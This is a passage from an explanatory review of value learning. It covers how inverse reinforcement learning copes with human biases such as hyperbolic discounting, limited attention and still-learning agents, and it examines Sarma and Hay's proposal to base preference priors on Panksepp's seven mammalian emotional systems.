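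A more serious problem is that many human errors are systematic biases, which do not average out over many observations as random errors do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a man who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will correctly predict his next cigarette but wrongly conclude that he values smoking, so checking those predictions will not expose the error. Behaviour that conflicts with this conclusion, such as buying nicotine patches, may expose it. The learner can explain the patches only by lowering β, which means treating the man as more random than he is.

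### A bias written into the planner: the cake and the meal

Psychologists and economists have described many systematic errors that people make. People overestimate their control over chance events, are too optimistic, and give too much weight to the near future. A designer who knows of such a bias can write it into the planner.

Take the weight people give to the near future. The planners so far multiply a reward by the same factor, such as 0.9, for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

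value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose Ruth is walking to a restaurant where a meal is worth 10 to her. Two steps before the meal she will pass a shop selling a cake worth 6, and she has room for only one.

| Steps before the cake | Value of the cake | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

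Five steps before the shop, she prefers the meal and phones the restaurant to order it. Two steps before the shop, her preference flips to the cake, and she buys it when she gets there.

A robot that assumes consistent planning with a factor of 0.9 sees her take the cake now over a meal two steps away. It infers that the cake is worth more than 0.81 times the meal, or more than 8.1 on a scale where the meal is worth 10, when the true figure is 6. The phone call is evidence against the robot's assumption. With a constant factor, the comparison between two rewards two steps apart comes out the same from any distance, so no consistent planner would order the meal and then buy the cake. But if the robot allows for random errors, it can explain one of the two choices as an error. It will tend to choose the phone call, even though the call is the better evidence, because noisy rationality makes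 errors more likely when the options are closer in value. From five steps away, the difference in value is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of what it is at the shop.

A robot that allows for the reversal can explain both choices without treating either as a slip. From the purchase alone, it learns only that the cake is worth more than a third of the meal's value of 10, or about 3.3, so Ruth could value either one more. If she did not foresee her change of mind when she phoned in the meal order, then the cake's value divided by 6 was less than 10/8. The cake is therefore worth between 3.3 and 7.5, which is less than the meal. This robot would suggest a street without a cake shop, whereas the first robot would have a cake waiting at home. A list of mammalian motives would not have helped either robot choose between the cake and the meal, because both are food.

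The second robot makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted numbers, 10 and 6, as what Ruth values and her preference at the shop window as a distortion. Most people who have regretted eating cake would agree, but someone could reasonably hold that Ruth knows best what she wants when she is standing in front of the cake.

### How Evans and colleagues inferred biases and preferences together

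Evans and colleagues built a learner of this second sort in 2015. A walker on a small map chooses between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The learner starts with flat priors over what the walker likes, what they believe about which places are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, how random their choices are, and whether their discounting is hyperbolic. A walker who discounts hyperbolically may be "naive" and expect to stick to the plan, or "sophisticated" and foresee the temptation.

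In one case the walker takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut store on the way and goes in. A consistent planner who preferred donuts would have gone to the other donut store, which was nearer at the start, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking. The learner infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive. If naive, the walker must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts when passing the store. In another case the walker takes a longer route to the café to avoid the tempting store, as a sophisticated planner would.

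In the third test's three episodes, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. A learner that assumes the walker is time-consistent infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. The learner that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. When 120 people rated ready-made explanations, having already seen the walker choose the café before, they favoured temptation. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, and the learner's top three were the same three explanations. On the three episodes, 54% of 50 judges thought that the walker preferred the café, which is close to both the learner's 0.59 and an even split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points,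 but the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. Agreement with human judges shows that the learner's inferences about temptation are roughly like people's, but not that it can find out what someone values. Evans and colleagues list a better standard for evaluating the learner among their priorities for further work.

The approach depends on the designer having listed the right biases. If a bias is missing, the learner attributes its effects to something that is on the list, perhaps a false belief or an unusual preference. Even with the right list, a short record of behavior often has several possible explanations. For example, a walker who takes the long way to the café may have been avoiding donuts or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

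According to Hong and colleagues' summary of *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer rewards better from an irrational person than from an optimal one. The paper describes a person standing near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

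### Planners learned from data

Since nobody has a complete list of biases, one option is to have the program learn the planner too. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on a range of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. That is unsurprising, given the proof that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit. In more recent work, the designer fixes the general form of the planner and the program learns the details.

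**Limited attention.** Drivers do not notice everything on the road. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who first picks which objects to keep in mind and then plans perfectly, as if nothing else were there. The driver tends to pick a set of objects that leads to a good plan, with a penalty of 1 for each object in it. Each driver also has weights that make them more or less likely to notice certain kinds of object. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice.

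Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers on a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each across 25 layouts. From the drives, their program recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but it did less well with parked cars, because a bias is hardest to measure where acting on it has the worst consequences. Hitting a parked car ends the drive and loses 100 points, compared with 10 for a cone, so almost every driver attends to parked cars whatever the weight, which makes the weight hard to infer from the driving.

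They then gave standard IRL 100 drives by one simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. The algorithm started with the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, increase random error or change the discount. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This poor fit shows that the planner was wrong, because no reward for ice reproduces the behaviour of someone who hasn't noticed it.

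In a larger test, they simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from recordings of real traffic, and recovered each driver's weights from 80 drives, about 12 minutes of driving. But a program generated all the behaviour in these experiments using the same model the learner assumed, and the learner knew the rewards. The experiments therefore show that a program can learn this planner when it is given the rewards. They leave open whether it could learn the planner and the rewards together, and whether human drivers fit the model.

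*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from human behaviour and lets how far people look ahead vary by situation. Fifty-two people crossed simulated streets and 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that they looked ahead without limit. The paper's method instead trains four planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different time horizons: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians, and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for drivers. Each planner uses a learned estimate for rewards beyond its horizon, and a separate network sets each planner's weight in each situation. The test used street layouts and traffic scenarios that were not in the training data.

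| Model | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight (standard IRL) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, more than half of the improvement came from limiting foresight at all, while for drivers most of it came from letting the depth of foresight vary. Copying observed behavior directly still gave the best predictions, though on the highway a simple rule based on time to collision did just as well.

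For anyone interested in values, the more important result is that the inferred rewards changed little. The new method's rewards correlated with those of standard IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, while two training runs of the new method correlated with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87. Replacing the planner therefore changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining the same program did. The better predictions support the new planner, but they don't show that its rewards are closer to the truth, because nobody has an independent record of what the participants valued from moment to moment.

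Kim, Jeong and colleagues looked for outside evidence about the planner. Among pedestrians, people who scored as more anxious on a questionnaire showed less variation in their inferred foresight (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033). After adjustment for task scores, the correlation shrank to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak support, but such questionnaires are one of the few ways to test a planner against something other than the behaviour it was fitted to.

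### People who are still learning what they like

All of these planners assume that the person already knows what each option is worth, which isn't true of somebody new to a city or to tea. If Ruth works through a shelf of unfamiliar teas, her early choices show what she expected to like. A robot that treats her choices in the first fortnight as an expert's will infer that she likes teas she was only trying out.

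*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from seeing a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. One of the two kinds of learner it covers is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do well here by crudely assuming that the person's favourite is whatever they chose last. In the simplest setting, the total loss from acting on this guess is at most 1 more than the learner's own.

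The observer cannot be sure of learning anything else. For every method of inference, there is some no-regret learner whose rewards the method keeps getting wrong, so its total error grows in proportion to time. This is because once Ruth has settled on Assam, she may never drink the other teas again, and then she behaves the same whether she finds oolong slightly worse or disgusting.

The other kind of learner chooses by noisy rationality, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. Such a person occasionally returns to inferior options, and how often they choose each one shows how much worse it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and the sum of all the rewards can recover the rewards with a shrinking average error. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can match this learner's choices equally well. How much an observer can learn about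 the rewards depends on how the person is assumed to learn, because someone who learns efficiently reveals less than someone who keeps making mistakes.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover a learner's current beliefs from its choices. This is like watching a friend play a row of slot machines, without seeing the payouts, and working out what the friend believes about each machine. Those beliefs may be false, but they drive the friend's choices. The calculation is reliable only while the friend is still exploring. After the friend settles on one machine, many different beliefs about the rest would produce almost the same behaviour. The observer also needs a good estimate of the probability of each choice at each moment, and has to know how uncertain the friend was at the start.

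They contrast this with an earlier result on recovering the machines' true payouts. An efficient player tries an inferior machine only about log T times in T rounds, so the error cannot fall faster than 1/√(log T). Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles the logarithm and lowers that limit by less than a third. A robot learning Ruth's tastes in tea should therefore pay most attention while she is still trying different teas, and should treat what it learns as her expectations.

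### How much damage a wrong planner does

No planner will describe a person exactly, so it matters whether small errors in the planner cause small or large errors in the inferred rewards. The two main analyses appear to conflict on this point.

Hong and colleagues first show that even a very small error in the planner can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. They measure the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted action probabilities and the person's real ones, which is zero when the two match. For any record of behaviour with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and for any nonzero planner error, they construct a person who fits the record but whose true rewards differ from the inferred ones by more than half the largest possible squared error. But this person is very strange, with a bias at exactly the actions in the record and not at the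 actions right beside them.

They then rule such people out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one reward goes up, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the planner

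where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the planner's error halves the limit on the damage. Hong and colleagues also bound the planner's own error when the bias is short-sightedness, in proportion to the error in the discount factor. That second limit is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, it comes to 50, which excludes almost nothing. These results therefore say that the damage shrinks as the planner improves, and say little about its size.

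Experiments by Hong and colleagues support this. They simulated short-sighted or overconfident people crossing a grid with traps, and others who misjudged a spacecraft's engines while landing it in the video game Lunar Lander. In all these simulations, small errors in the assumed planner went with small errors in the inferred rewards. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the assumed planner from near-perfect play to that imitation. The inferred reward improved as they did so. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and they improved the planner by mixing it with the right answer, a method nobody has outside an experiment.

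Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the learner is wrong by any amount about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, there is no guarantee that its error will be below 0.5. The result covers both perfect and noisy rationality.

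The reason is potential shaping, the bonuses that behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and Ruth's is really 0.89. A bonus h for being in the kitchen cancels out at 0.9, but at 0.89 it leaves a remainder of 0.9h − 0.89h = 0.01h. If h is 2, the remainder is 0.02 and hardly matters. If h is −1,000, the remainder is −10. At Ruth's discount factor, the trip for coffee is then worth −7.93 instead of 2.07, and the robot's rewards imply that she ought to stay in bed. Because h has no limit, even this tiny error in the discount factor can do unlimited damage. Errors of this size are normal, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting is as fragile.

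They prove a similar result about small errors in the observed behaviour itself. If Ruth makes coffee on 50.1% of mornings and tea on the rest, a shift of a fifth of a percentage point reverses the inferred preference, and a full reversal is the largest possible error on their scale. But Ruth is so nearly indifferent that she loses almost nothing if the robot serves her the wrong drink. The scale can exaggerate the harm because it records only the order of her preferences and ignores their strength. Hong and colleagues measure error by squared distance, which can understate the harm. As Skalse and Abate object, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for coffee are very close by that measure but lead to opposite actions.

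The two analyses are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function best fits the behaviour, which rules out hidden bonuses, and they average over the records that a person might produce. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and look for the worst one. Small errors in the planner therefore do limited damage when the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards, preferences respond smoothly to rewards, and the person's biases are not tailored to the record. The damage can be unlimited when the rewards are unrestricted and the error concerns patience or the consequences of actions. An error in β is harmless as long as β is constant.

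This gives assumptions about values another use. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. For Ruth, a prior that rules out a value of −1,000 for standing in a kitchen would do this, and the robot could then safely be slightly wrong about her patience. But if something terrible once happened to her in that kitchen, the same prior would exclude her true reward function, and a better model of how she plans would not fix that.

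## Starting from the motivational systems that mammals share

A prior that limits what a person might value has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour the robot interprets. Sarma and Hay base their prior on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. They rely mainly on the work of Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017), who spent nearly five decades mapping emotional circuits in the brains of rats, guinea pigs and other mammals.

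### Sarma and Hay's argument

Sarma and Hay's evidence is partly behavioural and partly anatomical. Humans are social animals, and many of the emotions that guide them, such as attachment, anger, playfulness, anxiety and the pain of loss, have recognisable counterparts in other mammals. The circuits behind these emotions lie mainly in the subcortex, the older structures beneath the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, which people use for language and planning). Mammalian species differ less in the subcortex than in the neocortex. If values grow out of emotions, people should share a core of values that comes from those older structures.

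A robot that begins with this core has less to learn, and Sarma and Hay suggest that the core may be much simpler than it appears from human society. People with compatible values can take conflicting positions. In their example, one friend asks for Indian food because of the spice and another asks for Italian because of the noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. They hope that a capable machine would find such solutions to larger conflicts. They also imagine a system that starts with a mammalian core and gradually refines it by analysing all of human literature, film and online news, until the core reflects human society.

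The restaurant example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The friends could settle their dispute because one restaurant could give them the different things they wanted. Two people who want the same house share a value and still conflict, and such competition is one reason mammals have a circuit for anger. A shared core might make people easier to understand without making their wishes easier to reconcile.

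Sarma and Hay are also unclear about whose motives the list describes. For IRL, it has to be a set of hypotheses about people, so that the robot can predict that Ruth will be upset if her husband leaves and take that into account. But they also describe desirable behaviour in an artificial agent as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", which suggests a robot with mammalian motives of its own. Some researchers do build similar agents, and *Artificial Emotion* (2025) surveys programs whose reward signals shape their behaviour much as emotions would. It is useful for a robot to predict when people will get angry, but dangerous for it to get angry itself. Russell's first principle would rule out a robot with its own motives anyway, because his machine has no purpose of its own.

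### How Panksepp identified an emotional system

Panksepp's main tool was an electrode that delivers a current to one spot in a living animal's brain. He counted a spot as part of an emotional system if stimulating it reliably produced a coherent pattern of emotional behaviour, such as an attack or a distress call, and if the animal showed that it liked or disliked the stimulation. The animal could show this by working to switch the current on or off, or by returning to or avoiding the place where it had felt it.

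*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes Jaak Panksepp's doctoral research, in which he produced two kinds of attack in rats by stimulating their brains with electric current. In one, the rat attacked another rat in apparent fury and would work to turn the current off. In the other, it quietly bit a mouse, as a predator does, and would work for more current. The furious attack belongs to RAGE, Panksepp's system for anger, and the quiet bite to SEEKING, his system for exploring and pursuing things. An observer who recorded only that the rats attacked would have missed this difference in motivation.

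Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, argues that these circuits are in corresponding places in every mammal tested and still work after surgeons remove the neocortex. People report matching emotions when surgeons stimulate the same places. The lowest structures need the least current, and he finds no good evidence that stimulating an animal's neocortex produces robust reward or punishment. He calls the circuits primary processes, learning, which attaches them to new objects and places, a secondary process, and thought a tertiary one. Mammals are most alike at the primary level and differ most at the tertiary level, which is roughly the division that Sarma and Hay's decomposition needs. Panksepp writes the names of the systems in capitals because he means the circuits, and he does not claim that FEAR in a rat is identical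 to fear in a person.

The on-off experiments matter for value learning because they seem to show whether an animal wants something or dreads it, which ordinary observation cannot settle. But even with electrodes, the experimenters have to assume that rats approach what they like, because pressing a switch is also behaviour, and a rat that worked for more of what it hated would behave the same way. This assumption is very reasonable, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

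### The seven systems

Panksepp proposed four systems in 1982 and seven by 1998. The table lists the seven with the brain regions that Sarma and Hay give for each. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain, the amygdala is a cluster of cells on each side of it, and the periaqueductal grey is a column of cells in the midbrain.

| System | Typical behaviour | Main brain regions | Usual feeling |
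|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | exploring, foraging, pursuing goals | ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens | pleasant |
| RAGE | attacking a particular threat or rival | medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey | unpleasant |
| FEAR | freezing, then fleeing | central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey | unpleasant |
| LUST | courting and mating | anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus | pleasant |
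| CARE | nurturing the young | ventromedial hypothalamus | pleasant |
| PANIC/GRIEF | crying out for lost companions | periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate | unpleasant |
| PLAY | wrestling and chasing | midline thalamus | pleasant |

The last column follows Davis and Montag. Sarma and Hay's descriptions are less clear-cut. In their account, a threatened animal that searches for shelter is also using SEEKING, and the winner of a fight may enjoy its rage.

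SEEKING works through dopamine, a chemical messenger that cells in the ventral tegmental area send to the nucleus accumbens. Animals will learn almost any response that delivers current to this pathway. McNaughton (2020), in *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology*, points out that Panksepp relied on this effect more than on any distinctive behaviour when he assigned the dopamine centres to SEEKING. The current also excites nerve fibres that only pass by the electrode, so the reward may originate somewhere else. Doctors have also stimulated the pathway in people with severe, treatment-resistant depression. Depression scores halved in five of ten patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When the electrodes were in a nearby tract, the medial forebrain bundle, six of seven patients recovered, and the benefit lasted for the 33 weeks of the study. These groups are small, and relief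 from depression does not show that the pathway is an emotion.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, doubts that SEEKING is an emotional system. The pathway can lead to extremely diverse behaviours, so he prefers to call it a broad system for motivation and learning. If he is right, a robot can infer from the existence of SEEKING that Ruth pursues what she values, but very little about what she values. *Affective Neuronal Selection* (2013) divides the system into a "wanting" part, which depends on dopamine, and a "liking" part, in which the brain's own opioids are important. What people pursue is mainly evidence of wanting, which can differ greatly from liking, as it does in a smoker who regrets every cigarette.

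The best evidence for RAGE comes from experiments on cats by Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger, which Davis and Montag review. Stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal grey made the cats aggressive. The experimenters then damaged one region and stimulated another. Damaging either of the other two regions stopped attacks triggered from the amygdala. Attacks triggered from the hypothalamus needed the periaqueductal grey but not the amygdala, and attacks triggered from the periaqueductal grey needed neither of the other regions. Cats with small lesions in the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed or attacked when they met a dog. These results are better evidence than stimulation alone because they show which parts of the circuit depend on which. Adolphs notes that serotonin and peptides such as tachykinin increase aggression even in animals as distant from mammals as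 lobsters and flies.

Researchers have worked out part of the mouse FEAR circuit in unusual detail. As a hawk's shadow approaches, activity builds in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eye. When this activity passes a threshold, cells in the periaqueductal grey respond, and the mouse freezes or runs depending on how near a hiding place is. Different parts of the periaqueductal grey deal with predators and with hostile members of the same species. In people, the peptide cholecystokinin can set off panic attacks. McNaughton and Jeffrey Gray also separate fear, in which an animal gets away from a danger, from anxiety, in which it holds back. McNaughton finds this distinction even within the periaqueductal grey. FEAR may therefore be two or more systems.

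These accounts contain less evidence about LUST. Its circuits are in the hypothalamus, which is sensitive to sex hormones. Female rats press a lever for access to a sexually active male. They wait longest to press again after he ejaculates, less after penetration without ejaculation, and least after mounting without penetration, so the motive seems to weaken as the rat is satisfied. McNaughton cites this experiment to show the limits of Panksepp's method. Rats press levers for many kinds of reward, and behaviour specific to food, mates or enemies appears only when the animal is close to them. The higher subcortex and the cortex must therefore control much of what an animal does to get what it wants.

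CARE depends on the hormone oxytocin. Davis and Montag describe eight female rats that lost their neocortex soon after birth, six of which went on to raise litters successfully, cleaning and suckling the pups as normal. The sample is small, but few people would doubt that mammals are motivated to look after their young. It is harder to say what else the motive covers. Adolphs warns that parenting, mating and play vary so much between species that broad comparisons are less useful for them than for defence and aggression. Sarma and Hay's robot, which works out that the family pet is nutritious, would need to know that people extend their care to an animal of another species, which it could not learn from rats and their pups.

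PANIC/GRIEF is the system behind the cries of a young mammal that has lost its mother. Panksepp noticed that opioid withdrawal resembles the distress of a broken relationship, and guessed that the brain's own opioids are involved in attachment. His research group found that low doses of morphine calmed separated puppies, and his laboratory later mapped the places in the guinea pig brain where electrical stimulation produces distress calls. According to *Emotional pain in non-human mammals*, a review from July 2026, stimulating such places produces full calls even in animals without a neocortex. The review also cautions against treating these calls as interchangeable with evidence of grief. Panksepp later predicted that opioids would reduce suicidal thoughts, and a randomised, placebo-controlled trial found that very low doses of the opioid buprenorphine did so. This is a notable success for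 the theory, but opioids relieve several sorts of distress, and the trial could not isolate the pain of separation.

The evidence for PLAY comes from young rats, which wrestle and pin each other down. Panksepp's group removed the neocortex from newborn rats and found that they later played as vigorously as others and invited play as often. They pinned their partners less often and for less time, which the researchers attributed to clumsiness and a weaker sense of touch. A much smaller injury to one part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, reduced pinning by 73% and made the rats less inclined to start playing. In an informal test, 16 graduate students watched a rat without a neocortex and an intact rat play for half an hour, and most misidentified which was which. Davis and Montag conclude that the rat without a neocortex seemed normal, but students who saw no difference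 would have been right about half the time. If well over half were wrong, the rats probably did behave differently, in some way that the students misread.

Playing rats also chirp at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Panksepp reports that rats will work to receive electrical stimulation at every place in the brain where it produces these chirps. Because rats seek out the stimulation and respond to it with the same call they make in play, it is more likely that the stimulation produces a state they enjoy in ordinary life.

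### Evidence from people

When surgeons stimulate these subcortical regions in patients, the patients report intense emotions that match the behaviour of animals stimulated in the same places. The feelings arise for no apparent reason and fade soon after the current stops. Brain imaging gives more mixed results. In a study by Antonio Damasio and colleagues, people recalled sad, happy, angry and frightening episodes from their lives. Blood flow rose mainly in subcortical regions and fell mainly in the neocortex. But Adolphs describes a large study in which watching emotional films involved large areas of the neocortex. The pattern of activity predicted fear, disgust, amusement and calmness well, but not guilt, boredom or craving. He suspects that thinking about how to rate their feelings affected the participants' brain activity. If so, the scans partly reflect the concepts people use for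 emotions.

Children born without a cerebral cortex smile and laugh in situations that would please other children, and fuss, arch their backs and cry in situations that would upset other children. This is probably the best human evidence that emotional behaviour doesn't need a cortex. It is weaker evidence of which systems exist, because smiling and crying alone can distinguish pleasant states from unpleasant ones, but not seven kinds of state.

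Single patients are harder to interpret. A man known as Patient B. lost much of his cortex and both amygdalae to an infection, yet his wife, the researchers and strangers all found that he had kept a full range of appropriate emotions. A woman known as S.M., who had also lost both amygdalae, could describe fear well but handled snakes and spiders freely and did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. Davis and Montag use Patient B. to argue that emotions survive without the amygdala, while Adolphs uses S.M. to argue that the state of fear depends on it. Both cases support a difference between having an emotion and having a concept of it, but they conflict on where fear is located in the brain.

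Panksepp and his colleagues also wrote a questionnaire, the Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales, which measures how readily people feel six of the seven emotions. They left out LUST because people might not answer honestly. *The German version of the brief affective neuroscience personality scales*, from 2023, adds LUST. Researchers have validated the original in ten languages and compared it with the "Big Five", the standard dimensions of personality. PLAY correlates with extraversion and SEEKING with openness. Agreeable people score high on CARE and low on RAGE. FEAR, RAGE and PANIC/GRIEF correlate with low emotional stability. Conscientiousness doesn't correlate consistently with any of the six, and Davis and Montag suggest that it reflects control by the neocortex.

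These correlations would help a learner model how people differ from one another, but they are weak evidence for the circuits. People who already had the theory in mind wrote the questionnaire. McNaughton objects that such scales still come from ordinary language about feelings and that nothing ties them to the brain. A person who reports often feeling playful would probably also report being outgoing, whether or not mammals have a PLAY circuit.

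### The dispute over circuits, feelings and categories

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues against using the word "emotion" for anything other than humans. According to the 2025 review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, he speaks instead of "survival circuits", which detect and respond to challenges an animal must meet. McNaughton says this term covers the same lower circuits that Panksepp studied. LeDoux and Panksepp therefore disagree less about whether the circuits exist than about what can be inferred from them about an animal's feelings.

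Panksepp replied to such critics that rewards and punishments normally come with feelings in people, so anyone who thinks they work unconsciously in other mammals needs to explain how. He also pointed out that stimulating the neocortex is the hardest way to produce reward and punishment, though it should be the easiest if feelings arose only when the neocortex registered activity in lower brain regions. And people who have lost the entire insula, a part of the cortex that many researchers connect with feelings, still feel pain and pleasure and stay attached to their families.

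The reply about the insula works against anyone who locates feelings there. The argument from stimulation is weaker, because in an animal with an intact brain, current in the midbrain also affects the cortex, and the feeling could arise there. An animal without a cortex still shows emotional behaviour, but LeDoux never denied the behaviour. Panksepp regarded an extra stage in the cortex as an unnecessary complication, but this is a reason to prefer his simpler account only if it explains everything that people report about their feelings.

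The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with Panksepp about what emotions are. In her theory of constructed emotion, people make their emotions largely through social inference, so "fear" would be a human way of grouping varied states and might not correspond to any single circuit. Sarma and colleagues report in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* that she also thinks much of the animal research may rest on questionable interpretations of studies whose methods may be unreliable and whose results may not generalise. They treat the matter as open, although their own proposal depends on the research she doubts.

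Panksepp partly answered this. He accepted that thought and social learning mix the primary emotions into jealousy, shame and guilt, and that animals can teach researchers little about that stage, but he denied that these constructed emotions could exist without the older circuits beneath them. He also held that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth. To support this, Davis and Montag cite an experiment in which surgeons redirected ferrets' visual signals to the auditory cortex, which then learned to process vision. If he was right, people learn everything they value beyond the primary circuits, which would leave no room for the motives that Sarma, Safron and Hay listed in 2018 as biological but specific to humans. But the experiment shows only that a piece of cortex can take on a different sense, which leaves open whether it begins with any leanings about what to want.

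Recent work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Beyond Right and Wrong*, published in 2025, compares the two camps and finds that they mostly ask different questions. Theories of basic emotions address how emotions evolved, while the theory of constructed emotion addresses what causes a feeling. In both accounts, these processes guide an individual towards actions that serve its survival and well-being. *Affect before diagnosis*, from June 2026, restates Panksepp's position for psychiatrists, including his claim that the primary states do not derive from cognition. In September 2026, Adolphs proposed distinguishing emotional states from emotional concepts and conscious experiences. He thinks that the states depend on subcortical circuits in both humans and animals, that the concepts depend on the cortex, and that Barrett's theory is about the concepts.

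A constructionist could reasonably reject that settlement, since it accepts the other side's account of the emotions themselves. It also doesn't answer Barrett's criticism of the methods. If the experiments are unreliable, addressing a different question from hers doesn't fix that.

### What a value learner needs

If a bull runs at Ruth while she is crossing a field, a robot can predict that she wants to get away if it knows that mammals defend themselves against large animals that charge. LeDoux's survival circuits and Panksepp's FEAR system would supply that assumption equally well, so a learner does not need to know whether rats feel anything.

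The learner also doesn't need "fear" to be a natural category. If one circuit deals with predators and another with hostile members of the same species, the designer can enter them as two motives. That might be an improvement, because Ruth may want a fence between herself and the bull but an apology from a rude neighbour. The learner does need a reliable link between kinds of situation and what people want in them. It also needs to know whether people want more or less of each kind of situation, and to have some idea of how much the answer varies between individuals. Barrett's doubts about the reliability of the animal studies are therefore a bigger problem for the proposal than LeDoux's doubts about feelings or her own doubts about categories.

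LeDoux's distinction does matter when a robot has to decide whether fright belongs to a person's reward function or to her planner. Suppose Ruth has a bad tooth, gets as far as the dentist's door and turns back in fright. If the robot treats avoiding frightening things as part of her reward function, it will help her cancel the appointment. If it treats her fright as part of the planner, it will conclude that she wants the tooth out and that a circuit that evolved for quicker dangers is getting in the way, so it will help her through the door. Adolphs describes emotions as states that take priority over slower, goal-directed behaviour, which is compatible with both interpretations. The robot cannot work out which is right by finding the circuit in her brain. Sarma and Hay treat all seven systems as part of a person's values, which is a further normative assumption that they do not discuss.

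The evidence is also strongest for defence and aggression, which would mostly help a robot learn what to keep away from people. CARE, PLAY and PANIC/GRIEF matter more to Sarma and Hay's hope that a robot would understand a family and its pet, but the experiments on them show only that these motives exist, not how far they extend in humans.

Panksepp's list of seven systems also omits hunger, thirst and the wish to be warm, which are among the plainest motives that people share with other mammals. He classed hunger and thirst as "homeostatic" affects, which regulate the body, and put the pleasures and pains of the senses in another group. He concentrated on the emotional systems because he thought they had more to do with mental illness and personality, and he never meant the seven as a complete list of what mammals want. A robot that treated the list as complete would have no reason to expect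 Ruth to prefer a warm bed to a cold kitchen, though it might expect her to enjoy her husband's company. A designer can easily add hunger, thirst and warmth, which the dispute about emotions hardly affects.

### The proposal to replicate the research first

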